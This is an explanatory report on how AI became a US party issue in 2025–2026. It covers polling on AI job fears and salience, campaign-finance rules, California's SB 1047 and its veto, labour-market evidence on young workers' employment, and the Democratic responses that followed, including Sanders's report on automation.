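# How AI became a party issue in the United States: job fears, populism and the AI safety campaign groups

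## What it means for AI to be a party issue, and how things stood before 2025

Between 2025 and the end of 2026, artificial intelligence (AI) went from a minor issue in United States politics to a more central one. Candidates began to campaign on it, factions inside both parties fought over it, and rich donors funded groups to promote or resist its regulation. A common explanation is that Americans came to fear for their jobs. Whether that is right depends partly on what "party issue" means, because the phrase covers several things that can happen separately.

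In this report, frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time and the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. AI safety advocacy means organised efforts to secure rules or limits on those models because of the severe harm they might do.

### Worry, salience and partisan division

Worry about AI does not necessarily affect how people vote, and AI can influence votes without dividing the parties. Political scientists call the weight voters give an issue its salience, which is separate from their opinions about it. Partisan division is a lasting difference between the parties on an issue.

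Worry about AI is widespread and close to identical in the two parties. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* gives the share of people who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life as 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats. Salience was another matter. When AP-NORC pollsters asked people in December 2025 to name five problems for the government to work on, only 3% mentioned anything to do with technology, AI or social media, according to *What the public really thinks about AI*. In a survey by Navigator, another pollster, 7% put AI among their top five issues. (The form of the question matters a good deal here. Someone who would never bring up AI unprompted may still say yes when a pollster asks whether it is important, so figures from the two sorts of question cannot go on one trend line.)

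Neither party had a clear advantage with voters on AI. In a poll of 1,000 registered voters that The Washington Times (2026) reported in March, 20% thought Republicans were better on the issue and 19% thought Democrats were. A third said neither party was adequate, and another 24% saw little difference between them.

AI's low salience may not last. Speakers in a discussion published by The Argument, an online magazine, compared AI with abortion. Polls gave little warning of how badly Republicans would suffer over abortion in 2022 until the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, and on that view AI would become a voting issue once a feared harm occurred. Leicht, in *Seductive Salience*, disputes the usual expectation that AI will rank with abortion or the cost of living as an issue, and predicts that "AI politics will be about politics, not AI". Experimental evidence also suggests that raising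 the subject can backfire. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and showed some of them competing political messages about AI and automation. The messages moved people's policy preferences in the expected directions but made them less willing to take part in political action, measured partly by signatures on online petitions. Signing a petition is very different from voting, but the result would help explain why politicians held back.

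Politicians can also be divided on an issue while their voters agree. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) compares surveys of local policymakers from 2022 and 2023. Republican officials were less supportive than Democratic ones of regulation and of policies on unemployment, safety and fairness, but the two groups differed less on what effects they expected AI to have. The gap on regulation may have been narrowing, since by 2023 a majority of Republican officials favoured it. Agreement among the public lasted into 2025 and 2026. Sanders and Schneier (2026) note in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* that more than 70% of likely voters in a May 2025 survey wanted state and federal regulators to have a role in AI policy. A 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center found majorities for more regulation across the political spectrum, according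 to ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*.

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) examines how such agreement breaks down, using a survey of 129 state legislators in 44 states and studies of debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Early bills drew votes from both parties because neither party owned the issue. Legislators could steer a bill towards a less controversial part of the policy process, which the researchers call "subsystem shopping". For example, they could treat a deepfake bill as a matter of elections or consumer protection. Doing so got harder as AI became attached to subjects on which the parties already had fixed positions, as lobbyists coordinated, and as mild measures gave way to enforceable ones. This fits the broader argument in *The Political Dynamics of Partisan Polarization* (Schmidt, Carmines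 and Sniderman, 2025) that partisans have polarised across whole domains of policy rather than one issue at a time. If so, voters could divide by party over AI because they already divide over labour policy or business regulation, even if they have thought little about AI itself.

AI is fully a party issue only if people care about it, it changes some of their votes, and the parties offer competing answers. A senator's speech is evidence about politicians, and an exit poll may be evidence of how much voters care about AI, but neither shows that Democratic and Republican voters want different things.

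### Elections, campaign money and the power to regulate

Candidates for Congress usually run first in a primary, where voters choose a party's nominee, and then in a general election against the other nominees. Where one party always wins the general election, its primary decides who holds the seat. Primaries also generally draw fewer voters, so the same amount of outside money can have more effect.

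Federal law limits money given to a candidate much more tightly than money spent on a candidate's behalf. In 2025–26 an individual may give a candidate's own committee $3,500 per election, or $7,000 for a primary and a general election together, according to PolicyRisk. A donor who wants to spend $10 million can give the rest to a super PAC, a political committee that may accept unlimited sums from individuals, companies, unions and other committees, but not from foreign nationals, federal contractors or national banks (MultiState, 2024). Super PACs cannot give money to candidates, according to *Limits on contributions made by nonconnected PACs* from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers these rules. They grew out of two 2010 court rulings, *Citizens United v. FEC* and *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*.

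A super PAC can make independent expenditures, which MultiState says must meet two conditions. The message must expressly call for the election or defeat of an identifiable candidate, either in plain words or in a form with no other reasonable reading. The spender must also not coordinate it with the candidate's campaign, because coordination turns the spending into a contribution, which a super PAC may not make. Spenders disclose these sums to the FEC in 24-hour and 48-hour reports, so the public can follow much of the money during a campaign. But totals of independent expenditures exclude lobbying, organising, and advertising that attacks a policy without asking for a vote.

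Donations to a social-welfare nonprofit are harder to trace. Under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, such a group may lobby and do some election work, generally without naming its donors. It may also give to a super PAC, which then reports the nonprofit's name, while the nonprofit's own donors can stay anonymous unless they choose to identify themselves.

States can regulate companies that do business within their borders, but Congress can override them by passing a federal law on the same subject, which is called preemption. In 2024 no federal law set safety requirements for frontier AI, so states were free to set their own, a freedom that later attempts to override state AI laws sought to remove. California mattered most because, by its governor's count, it was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

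### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. Brice (2024) wrote in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* that the bill would have set a de facto national standard, and the technology industry lobbied hard to stop it.

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train, and to expensive modified versions of those models. Before training began, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and withhold it if the risk was unreasonable. Critical harms included mass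 casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human supervision and did what would be a crime if a person did it, but they did not include job losses.

The bill would have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. The penalty for a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. The bill also included whistleblower protections, a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, and plans for a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.

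Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth organisation. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, supported it, according to *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. Elon Musk also supported it, though he called the decision "a tough call".

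Most of the industry opposed the bill. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for a veto and called the requirements premature. ThePrint reported that Google and Meta sent letters of concern. OpenAI (2024) told Wiener that frontier models needed federal rules "rather than a patchwork of state laws", and quoted his fellow Democrats in Congress to support its position. Anthropic (2024) ended up between the two sides. It had asked for amendments in July, got many of them, and wrote to the governor in August that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. Anthropic also thought the bill's backers had caused some of the opposition by paying too little attention, until very late, to the burdens the bill might create.

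One of those amendments narrowed the attorney general's power to sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. As Anthropic pointed out, the attorney general could still ask a court for an injunction before any harm occurred. KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'* overstates the change by reporting that the attorney general could no longer sue before a catastrophe.

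Open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify, caused the sharpest technical dispute. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), replied to critics, correctly, that the shutdown requirement applied only to models that developers themselves controlled. But developers still had to take reasonable care that copies and many modified versions posed no unreasonable risk, and a company has little control over those once it has published a model. Critics therefore had reason to think that some companies would publish less.

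Nearly all the politicians who fought the bill hardest in public were Democrats. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called it as "well-intentioned as it is ill-informed". London Breed, San Francisco's mayor and a longtime ally of Wiener, wanted more work done first. Eight House Democrats from California wrote to the governor with their objections. Two of them, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), then argued in a letter to the Assembly's speaker that the science of testing AI was too undeveloped to support such a law, and that the bill dealt with speculative misuse while fraud and non-consensual pornography were already happening. They acknowledged that they had defended California's privacy and clean-air laws against federal preemption, but wrote that the states should defer to Washington on AI. Democrats were arguing for federal control of AI well before a Republican administration did.

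The legislature passed the bill anyway. The Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May, the Assembly passed it 48 to 16 in August, and the Senate approved the Assembly's amendments 30 to 9, according to Plural Policy's *SB 1047* (2024).

Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor, vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to regulating models by their size. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", and that it put strict standards on even basic uses of a large model. The first objection has some merit. A state agency could have revised the computing threshold in later years, but the $100 million floor was written into the bill, so a dangerous model that cost less would have been exempt. The second objection is weaker, because the bill barred a release only where there was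 an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Newsom did not accept Lofgren and OpenAI's argument about federal power. He wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

Wiener complained that the veto message faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He also said polls showed overwhelming support for it in both parties. Even if they did, support in a poll doesn't show that an issue is salient to voters, and a governor can veto a popular bill fairly safely if few people will base their votes on it. On the day of the veto, Newsom also announced that he had enlisted AI experts to work with the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Wiener's next bill, SB 53 of 2025, drew on that group's recommendations and relied more on disclosure. According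 to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 53 as amended in the Assembly asked developers to say whether they could shut a model down, while SB 1047 would have required them to be able to.

### The 2024 presidential election and the factions

AI was hardly an issue in the 2024 presidential campaign, which ended five weeks after the veto. Voters encountered it mainly as a tool of deception. GZERO Media cites fake images of Taylor Swift endorsing Donald Trump and automated calls that imitated Joe Biden's voice and told people not to vote.

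The disputes that followed are easier to understand by faction than by party. Gage (2026) counts six factions in *The AI factions*, a Higher Ground Institute guide, and warns that their positions shift quickly. "Populist" here describes politics that sets ordinary people against an elite, in this case mainly technology companies and their owners.

- The Tech Right consists of technology investors and executives, mostly allied with the Trump administration, who want light regulation and a single federal law in place of state ones.
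- AI safety advocates think advanced AI could be catastrophic, want binding rules on frontier companies, and try to win over both parties.
- AI ethics groups concentrate on harms that are already happening, such as biased automated decisions, and do not spend money on elections.
- Left populists, whom Gage calls AI Populists, object to who controls AI more than to the technology, and want Democrats to become the party that stands up to the industry.
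- MAGA populists are Trump supporters who distrust the large technology companies and often oppose data centres, which puts them at odds with the Tech Right inside their own coalition.
- Pragmatists work on the wording of bills and stay out of campaigns.

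## Public fear of losing jobs to AI, and what the labour data show

### Amodei's warning and the replies

Many Americans already feared losing jobs to AI by May 2025. That month Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The losses would fall on technology, finance, law, consulting and similar professions. The prediction about entry-level jobs could come true without the one about unemployment, if companies stopped hiring junior analysts and paralegals but those people found other work. The five years run to the middle of 2030, so it is too early to call the forecast wrong.

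Axios reported that Amodei and others expected the job losses to come in stages. In 2025 companies mostly used AI to help their staff. They would then turn to agents, AI programs that carry out work by themselves, and would stop creating jobs, then stop filling vacancies, and then replace existing workers. If they are right, hiring would fall before layoffs began.

Amodei admitted that it was strange for a company to warn people about its own product, and said critics dismissed the warning as hype. He suggested, among other measures, a "token tax" that would send perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of a model to the government for redistribution.

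The White House had said little about the risk when the interview appeared. Its AI Action Plan, published that July, said AI would complement Americans' work rather than replace it. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser with a large following among MAGA populists, agreed with Amodei and told Axios that job losses would be a major issue in the 2028 presidential campaign.

Economists disagree about how AI will affect jobs. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, has revived an old idea called the Jevons paradox (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*). According to this idea, total demand for a resource may rise when it becomes cheaper to use. If AI made legal advice much cheaper, for example, clients might buy enough extra advice to keep as many lawyers busy as before.

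Amodei has moved back and forth on this. In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". By May he was using the Jevons argument, saying that if AI did 90% of a job, people would spend all their time on the other 10% and produce about ten times as much. In June he said that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". The May argument holds only while people still do part of the job better or more cheaply than AI, and a general substitute for human labour would leave no such part. So the disagreement is partly about how good AI will get, which labour statistics cannot show in advance.

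### What the polls found

Most Americans already thought AI would eliminate jobs when Amodei told Axios that most workers were unaware of what was about to happen, though they may not have expected the losses so soon. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), which reports a survey run with Bentley University, found that 79% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025 and 75% before that. Pew Research Center asks about the next 20 years. Its report *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) put the share expecting fewer jobs at 71%, up from 64% in 2024.

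Other polls ask about AI more generally. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys for Our World in Data and found more negative than positive views in all five. Roser used only surveys that recruit people at random, because online panels that anyone can join can give badly misleading results. The table includes four of these surveys, omitting the Annenberg Public Policy Center's, and adds a random-sample AP-NORC survey reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026).

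| Pollster and source | Dates in 2026 | Adults interviewed | Subject of the question | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quinnipiac, in Roser | March 19–23 | 1,397 | Whether AI will do more harm or more good | 55% more harm, 34% more good |
| Bentley-Gallup, in Gallup | May 4–11 | 3,270 | US jobs over the next 10 years | 79% expect AI to reduce them |
| Pew, in McClain and Park | June 22–28 | 3,488 | US jobs over the next 20 years | 71% fewer, 10% little difference, 5% more |
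| AP-NORC, in Labow | September 24–28 | 2,140 | Speed of AI development in the US | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |
| Ipsos for ABC News and The Washington Post, in Roser | October 9–13 | 2,545 | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 17% extremely bad, 2% extremely good |

Only two of these questions are about jobs, and neither is about the respondent's own job. People are also uneasy about AI for reasons other than unemployment. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that the government should make protecting workers a high priority, but about as many said the same of keeping AI under human control. In a separate Quinnipiac poll in September, 73% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

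Public concern about AI jumped well before the issue became political in 2025 and 2026, so a surge of fear does not easily explain the change. In Pew's surveys, the share of people more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, the first full year after the release of ChatGPT, and was still 52% in 2026. Expectations of job loss did rise over the last year or two, by six points in Gallup's surveys and seven in Pew's, but they were already high.

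The change was much larger among younger adults. In Gallup's surveys, the share of people aged 18 to 29 who thought AI would reduce jobs rose from 62% to 75% in one year, by which time only 5% expected it to add any. Pew found that general concern about AI in the same age group rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026. It fell from 56% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64 over the same period, which helps explain why the national figure barely moved.

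A gap between the parties has also opened since *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Bishop, 2025) reported the near-tie described earlier. By June 2026, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited, and nearly all of the change was among Democrats. On jobs, a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 Americans found 61% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans concerned (da Costa, *61% of Democrats Fear AI Job Loss, Compared To 47% of Republicans*). The gap is wider on questions about how fast AI is developing or how serious its risks are. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (YouGov, 2026) found that 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, against 29% of Republicans. YouGov uses the kind of opt-in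 panel that Roser excluded.

Some of this may have little to do with AI. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, found that Democrats attached more importance than Republicans to most issues in October 2026, as might be expected when their party was out of power. Labow found that similar shares of each party's voters thought protecting workers should be a high priority, but they differed more over environmental harm and competition with other countries.

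Neither party had gained an advantage on AI since the March poll mentioned earlier. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither to do a good job. Pew Research Center (2026) found in July that 51% of adults agreed with neither party's AI policies.

### How most people can be concerned and almost nobody name AI

Many people worry about AI taking jobs, but few call it the country's main problem. The polls behind these two findings ask different questions. In The Center Square's *Poll* (2026), taken in early June, 36% of 2,585 registered voters were "very concerned" about AI replacing them at work and another 34% were "somewhat concerned", which the headline combined into 70%. Gallup (2026) asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" It offers no list of answers, so people have to think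 of AI themselves and put it ahead of everything else.

Suppose pollsters asked the same 1,000 voters both questions. On the Center Square's figures, 360 would be very concerned about losing their jobs to AI and 340 somewhat concerned. Most of those 700 people also worry about prices, health care, immigration or the state of the government. Suppose also, using a ratio invented for this example, that one in a hundred of the very concerned, and none of the others, would name AI as the country's most important problem. About four people would give that answer, or 0.4%, which rounds to zero. The same voters can therefore produce both results, 70% fearing that AI will take their jobs and roughly 0% naming it as the main problem, without contradicting themselves.

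In actual polls, voters ranked other issues above AI. McGuire, in *The Coming AI Backlash*, argues that AI will be the most important issue of the 2028 election, but concedes that it did not appear in the latest results of Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series when he wrote. A month before the midterms, YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026) reported that the share of Americans naming inflation as their top issue had reached a new high. In late October, the economy, health care and the Iran war topped Saad's list of voters' priorities.

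But Gallup's question probably understates how much AI matters, because a graduate who can't find work and blames AI may well answer "unemployment" or "the economy". Noah Daponte-Smith, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told GZERO Media he expected AI to be "background music" in 2026, adding to anxiety about the economy without dominating the campaign. If so, job fears could affect an election without AI ranking high on a list of issues, but their effect would be very hard to separate from that of ordinary economic discontent.

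### What has happened to employment

The best-known evidence that AI has already eliminated jobs is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), a study of young workers by three Stanford economists. They used monthly payroll records for millions of people from ADP, a payroll processing company. They ranked occupations by exposure, meaning roughly how much of the work AI can do or help with, and tracked employment by age at each level of exposure from late 2022.

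Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to people the same age in less exposed occupations. Older workers in the exposed occupations kept their jobs, and their numbers mostly grew. The 13% figure comes from comparing workers at the same firm over the same period, so it shouldn't simply reflect exposed workers being in struggling companies. The fall was concentrated in occupations where people used AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them, as one would expect if AI were the cause.

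The main alternative explanation is that technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose. The economists found much the same pattern after excluding technology firms, which weakens that explanation but doesn't rule it out, since other firms employ programmers too. The timing also casts some doubt on AI as the cause, because employment began to diverge soon after ChatGPT came out, when AI tools were much weaker and few companies had reorganised around them.

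A team at the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, looked at the whole labour market and found no clear disruption. Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*, used the government's monthly household survey to ask how quickly the mix of occupations was changing. Their measure, a dissimilarity index, adds up the absolute change in each occupation's share of employment and halves the total:

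D = ½ × Σ |share now − share at the start|

If workers were split evenly between two occupations and the split became 55 to 45, the index would be 5%, meaning that 5% of workers would have to change occupation to restore the old mix. Over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, the US occupational mix changed only slightly faster than it had in the early years of the internet, and the change had begun before ChatGPT came out. The study also found no increase in the share of unemployed people coming from exposed occupations.

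These two studies could both be right, though people often cite them against each other. At a rough guess, workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations hold 2% of all jobs. If 13% of those jobs disappeared, national employment would fall by about 0.26%. That would barely show in an index covering workers of all ages, particularly if companies were hiring older people in the same occupations. The Yale result is strong evidence against the claim that AI had transformed the labour market by mid-2025, but much weaker evidence on whether AI had made it harder to get a first job.

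Data from 2026 show a similar pattern. Lichtenberg reports that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. The unemployment rate in June was 4.2%, and job openings roughly matched the number of people looking for work. Unemployment had not risen faster among workers more exposed to AI, which McCrory measured by how many of their tasks people use Claude, Anthropic's model, to automate. But hiring of young workers in highly exposed jobs had softened over the previous year, which he said was consistent with the Stanford research.

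McCrory works for a company with an interest in how people answer this question, but his conclusion doesn't fit well with his own chief executive's warnings. A more serious problem is that the government classifies unemployed people by their last job, so someone who has just left college and never had a job doesn't belong to any occupation. A comparison of unemployment across occupations will therefore miss many of the people Amodei's forecast is about. Payroll studies are a better test because they can pick up a fall in junior hiring.

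Overall job growth had been poor. The economy added only 116,000 jobs in all of 2025 and lost 92,000 in February 2026, according to GZERO Media. These totals don't separate the effect of AI from other reasons employers were cautious, but they do show that work was hard to find when people were hearing about AI and jobs.

What people mostly hear about is layoffs. Meta and Microsoft cut a combined 23,000 positions on one day in April 2026 and cited AI investment as the reason, according to The Next Web (2026), which put job cuts across the technology sector at more than 96,000 for the year so far. Such counts are weak evidence that AI is replacing people, for several reasons:

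- A company that cuts staff to pay for AI investment is not necessarily using AI to do their work. It may just need the money for chips and data centres.
- Executives choose the explanation. Investors may prefer to hear that a company is becoming more efficient through AI than that it hired too many people or is selling less.
- Journalists sometimes make the connection themselves. Axios listed cuts at Microsoft, Walmart and the security company CrowdStrike alongside Amodei's warning, but of the three it quoted only CrowdStrike as giving AI as a reason, for 500 jobs.
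- Announcements are not a measure of employment. They can include posts abroad or posts that were already vacant, and they take no account of hiring elsewhere.

The number of job cuts attributed to AI is also small next to ordinary turnover. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks announced job cuts, counted about 1.2 million in 2025, and employers gave AI as the reason for about 55,000. US employers lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people in a normal month. But layoff counts can also understate AI's effect, because they miss companies that quietly stop recruiting graduates.

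So far there is decent evidence that AI has reduced openings for young people in some occupations, but little sign of wider job losses. This evidence all concerns the effects of past models, used by companies that were still learning how to use them. McCrory did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year, partly because no occupation in the government's main database has all its tasks handled by Claude. That could change quickly, since McGuire cites two studies which estimate that the capabilities of leading models have doubled about every four months since 2024.

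### Which workers are exposed, and how they vote

Earlier waves of automation mostly hit factory workers. The occupations most exposed to current AI are mostly desk jobs, and many require a degree. Some workers are much better placed than others to find other work, so exposure alone doesn't show how much danger they face. In a Brookings Institution analysis, *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) tried to account for this by combining exposure with savings, age, transferable skills and the number of jobs available nearby.

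Of about 37 million workers in the quarter most exposed to AI, about 26 million were in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt. About 6 million workers were both highly exposed and poorly placed to cope. Most of them held clerical and administrative jobs, and 86% were women. This suggests that junior consultants, a common example in warnings about AI, may not be typical of the workers who would suffer most.

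Education is a rough guide to how workers in jobs exposed to AI vote. College graduates favoured Kamala Harris over Donald Trump by 57% to 41% in 2024, while voters without a degree favoured Trump by 56% to 42%, according to Pew's *Behind Trump's 2024 Victory* (2025). Since graduates hold a disproportionate share of exposed jobs, workers in those jobs probably lean Democratic on average. It is harder to tell how the clerical workers in the Brookings analysis lean, because many have no degree.

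Fear follows a similar pattern. Da Costa reports that college graduates were the group most worried about AI and jobs in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, although half of them used AI tools regularly. That may explain some of the partisan gap, since Democrats now include more graduates than Republicans do. Democratic politicians would also then hear more about the subject from their own voters. But this can't be the full explanation, because 47% of Republicans were concerned too.

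People without desk jobs have their own reasons to worry about AI. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, spoke to Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota whose greatest concern about AI was that self-driving trucks would take jobs, including his own. Truck driving would score fairly low on measures of AI exposure built around chatbots. If fear of AI affects votes, it will do so through what people believe about their jobs, even if those beliefs don't match their measured exposure.

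### Whether automation changes votes

Some evidence suggests that automation has moved votes before. In *Political machinery*, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) estimated each area's exposure to industrial robots from the industries that employed its residents, then compared its Republican vote in the 2016 presidential election with that in 2012. Trump gained more in areas with greater exposure, even after they allowed for education, race and competition from imports. They calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and so the presidency, if exposure to robots had not grown in the years before the election.

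The general finding is more convincing than the calculation about Clinton. Trump won each of those states by less than one percentage point, so almost anything that helped him slightly could have decided the result. The study also compared places rather than people, so it cannot show whether the workers displaced by robots switched to Trump or their neighbours did.

In *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) studied individual voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. A person's current job is a misleading guide to their exposure to robots, since a worker displaced by a robot may now be doing something else. They therefore used characteristics such as age and education to predict which occupations each person would probably have entered before robots spread. They combined these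 predictions with how easily a machine could do those jobs and how fast the country was installing robots. People with greater exposure were more likely to support radical-right parties, even after the researchers allowed for attitudes to immigration and cultural change.

AI may not have the same effect. The voters in these studies had lived through years of industrial decline, whereas most Americans who fear AI have not yet lost anything to it. Many of the people exposed to AI are urban graduates, a group that has been moving away from the populist right. The politicians who benefited from automation also rarely talked about robots. Trump campaigned in 2016 against trade deals and immigration, so automation seems to have helped a candidate who blamed job losses mainly on other things.

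Experiments suggest that the political effect of these fears depends heavily on that question of blame. In three survey experiments for *No Rage Against the Machines*, Zhang (2019) told American workers about the effects of automation. This convinced them that automation threatened jobs but didn't change their views on welfare, immigration or trade. *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (Menon and Zhang, 2025) tested whether urgency would make a difference by telling people that powerful AI would arrive either in the near future or only decades later. The timing had little effect on support for retraining or a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone.

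In the experiment described earlier, the competing political messages that Battiston and colleagues used changed people's policy preferences, which this more neutral information had not done. All of these experiments measured reactions to a few minutes of reading, which is a poor substitute for losing a job or hearing the same message throughout a campaign. Still, they suggest that telling people AI will take their jobs has little political effect unless someone also tells them whom to blame and what to demand. Daponte-Smith was watching for a politician who might do for AI what Trump had done for trade.

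## How Democrats and Republicans took up job loss

In the summer of 2025, neither party had a settled position on AI and jobs. Soon after the White House published its AI Action Plan that July, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, tried to predict in *AI & Jobs* how they would divide. He expected Democrats to campaign against AI and the large technology companies over job losses, and Republicans to defend AI by pointing to economic growth and new manual jobs.

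### Why Leicht expected the parties to divide

Attacking AI suited the Democrats' populist wing, which already campaigned against large corporations and spoke of threats to workers' security and dignity. It would also set Democrats apart from Republicans who claim to be on the workers' side, because the Trump administration had openly allied itself with technology executives. This reasoning assumes that populists would set the party's message, and that Democrats who wanted to attack AI companies would do so over jobs rather than one of their several other grievances. Leicht thought attacking AI would appeal most to Democrats if they nominated an economic populist for president in 2028.

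Republicans were in office, and Leicht argued that a party gains little by campaigning against something that happens while it governs, whether that is inflation, unemployment or the spread of AI. Turning against AI would also split the Tech Right from MAGA populists and cost the party donations. This holds only if voters blame the president's party for what private companies do, and if Republicans in Congress stay close to the president's position even when their own voters are worried.

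Leicht also expected job losses to fall mostly on young people in cities, who lean Democratic, because AI threatens office jobs more than manual ones and junior staff more than senior staff. Democratic politicians would then hear demands for action from their own voters, while Republicans could treat the losses as a problem for the other party's voters. Leicht was unsure the parties would divide this way, because he thought anxiety about losing a job mattered more in politics than actual losses, and the most anxious people might not be those most at risk.

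Republicans could also tell a hopeful story, in which the country loses some office work but gains manual jobs building data centres and other AI infrastructure. Leicht saw the beginnings of this story in the Action Plan. He thought it could succeed even if the construction created few jobs, since politicians can hold campaign events at a building site however few people work there. The story depends on voters welcoming the construction and believing that the work will last.

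Leicht did not think any of this would necessarily lead to strong AI regulation. Some people were counting on job losses to build support for regulation, but he warned them that Republicans had every reason to stop voters from connecting the two.

### What Democrats proposed

Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent who sits with the Senate Democrats, acted much as Leicht had predicted. In October 2025 his staff on the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee published *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (Senate HELP Committee Minority Staff, 2025), which estimated that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million US jobs within ten years. Axios' *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds* (2025) presented it as part of a wider Democratic effort to make the threat to workers central to the debate over AI regulation.

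Sanders's staff produced the estimate by asking ChatGPT to go through the federal government's descriptions of every occupation and predict which tasks AI and automation could perform. According to the results, nearly nine in ten fast-food and counter workers could lose their jobs, as could 64% of accountants and almost half of all truck drivers. The staff admitted that nobody knows what will happen and that their method had "all the inherent limitations of ChatGPT". The estimate is a poor forecast because employers may not find it worth paying for a machine that could do a task, and because the total leaves out any jobs created.

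The estimate was more effective politically. Most warnings had been about office workers, but six of the ten occupations with the largest predicted losses were in fast food, shops, warehouses and home care. That made it harder to dismiss AI as a problem for urban professionals. Sanders also made the argument to a conservative audience in an article for Fox News on the same day, according to Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Releases Report on Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers*.

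His staff's main remedies would work in different ways:

- A 32-hour working week with no loss of pay would let workers take part of the gain from higher productivity as free time.
- Large corporations would pay a "robot tax", an excise tax on AI and automation, and the government would spend the money on workers who lost out.
- Congress would end tax breaks that let companies deduct the cost of investments immediately, which make a machine cheaper relative to an employee. The staff put the revenue at about $1.5 trillion over ten years.
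- Large companies would transfer at least 20% of their stock to workers over ten years and let workers fill at least 45% of board seats. They would also pay severance in shares to anyone they laid off because of AI.
- The WARN Act, which makes large employers give notice of mass layoffs, would cover smaller layoffs too. Companies would have to report when automation was the cause.

The staff also called for a ban on stock buybacks, a minimum wage of at least $17 an hour, pensions for all workers and the repeal of the Taft-Hartley Act, a 1947 law that restricts unions. The left of the party wanted most of this long before ChatGPT. Leicht was right that AI fits Democratic populism, but it fits so easily that it became another argument for the same policies. Most of these measures would help people who lost jobs in a recession as much as people who lost them to AI, and they would do little to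 limit what AI companies build.

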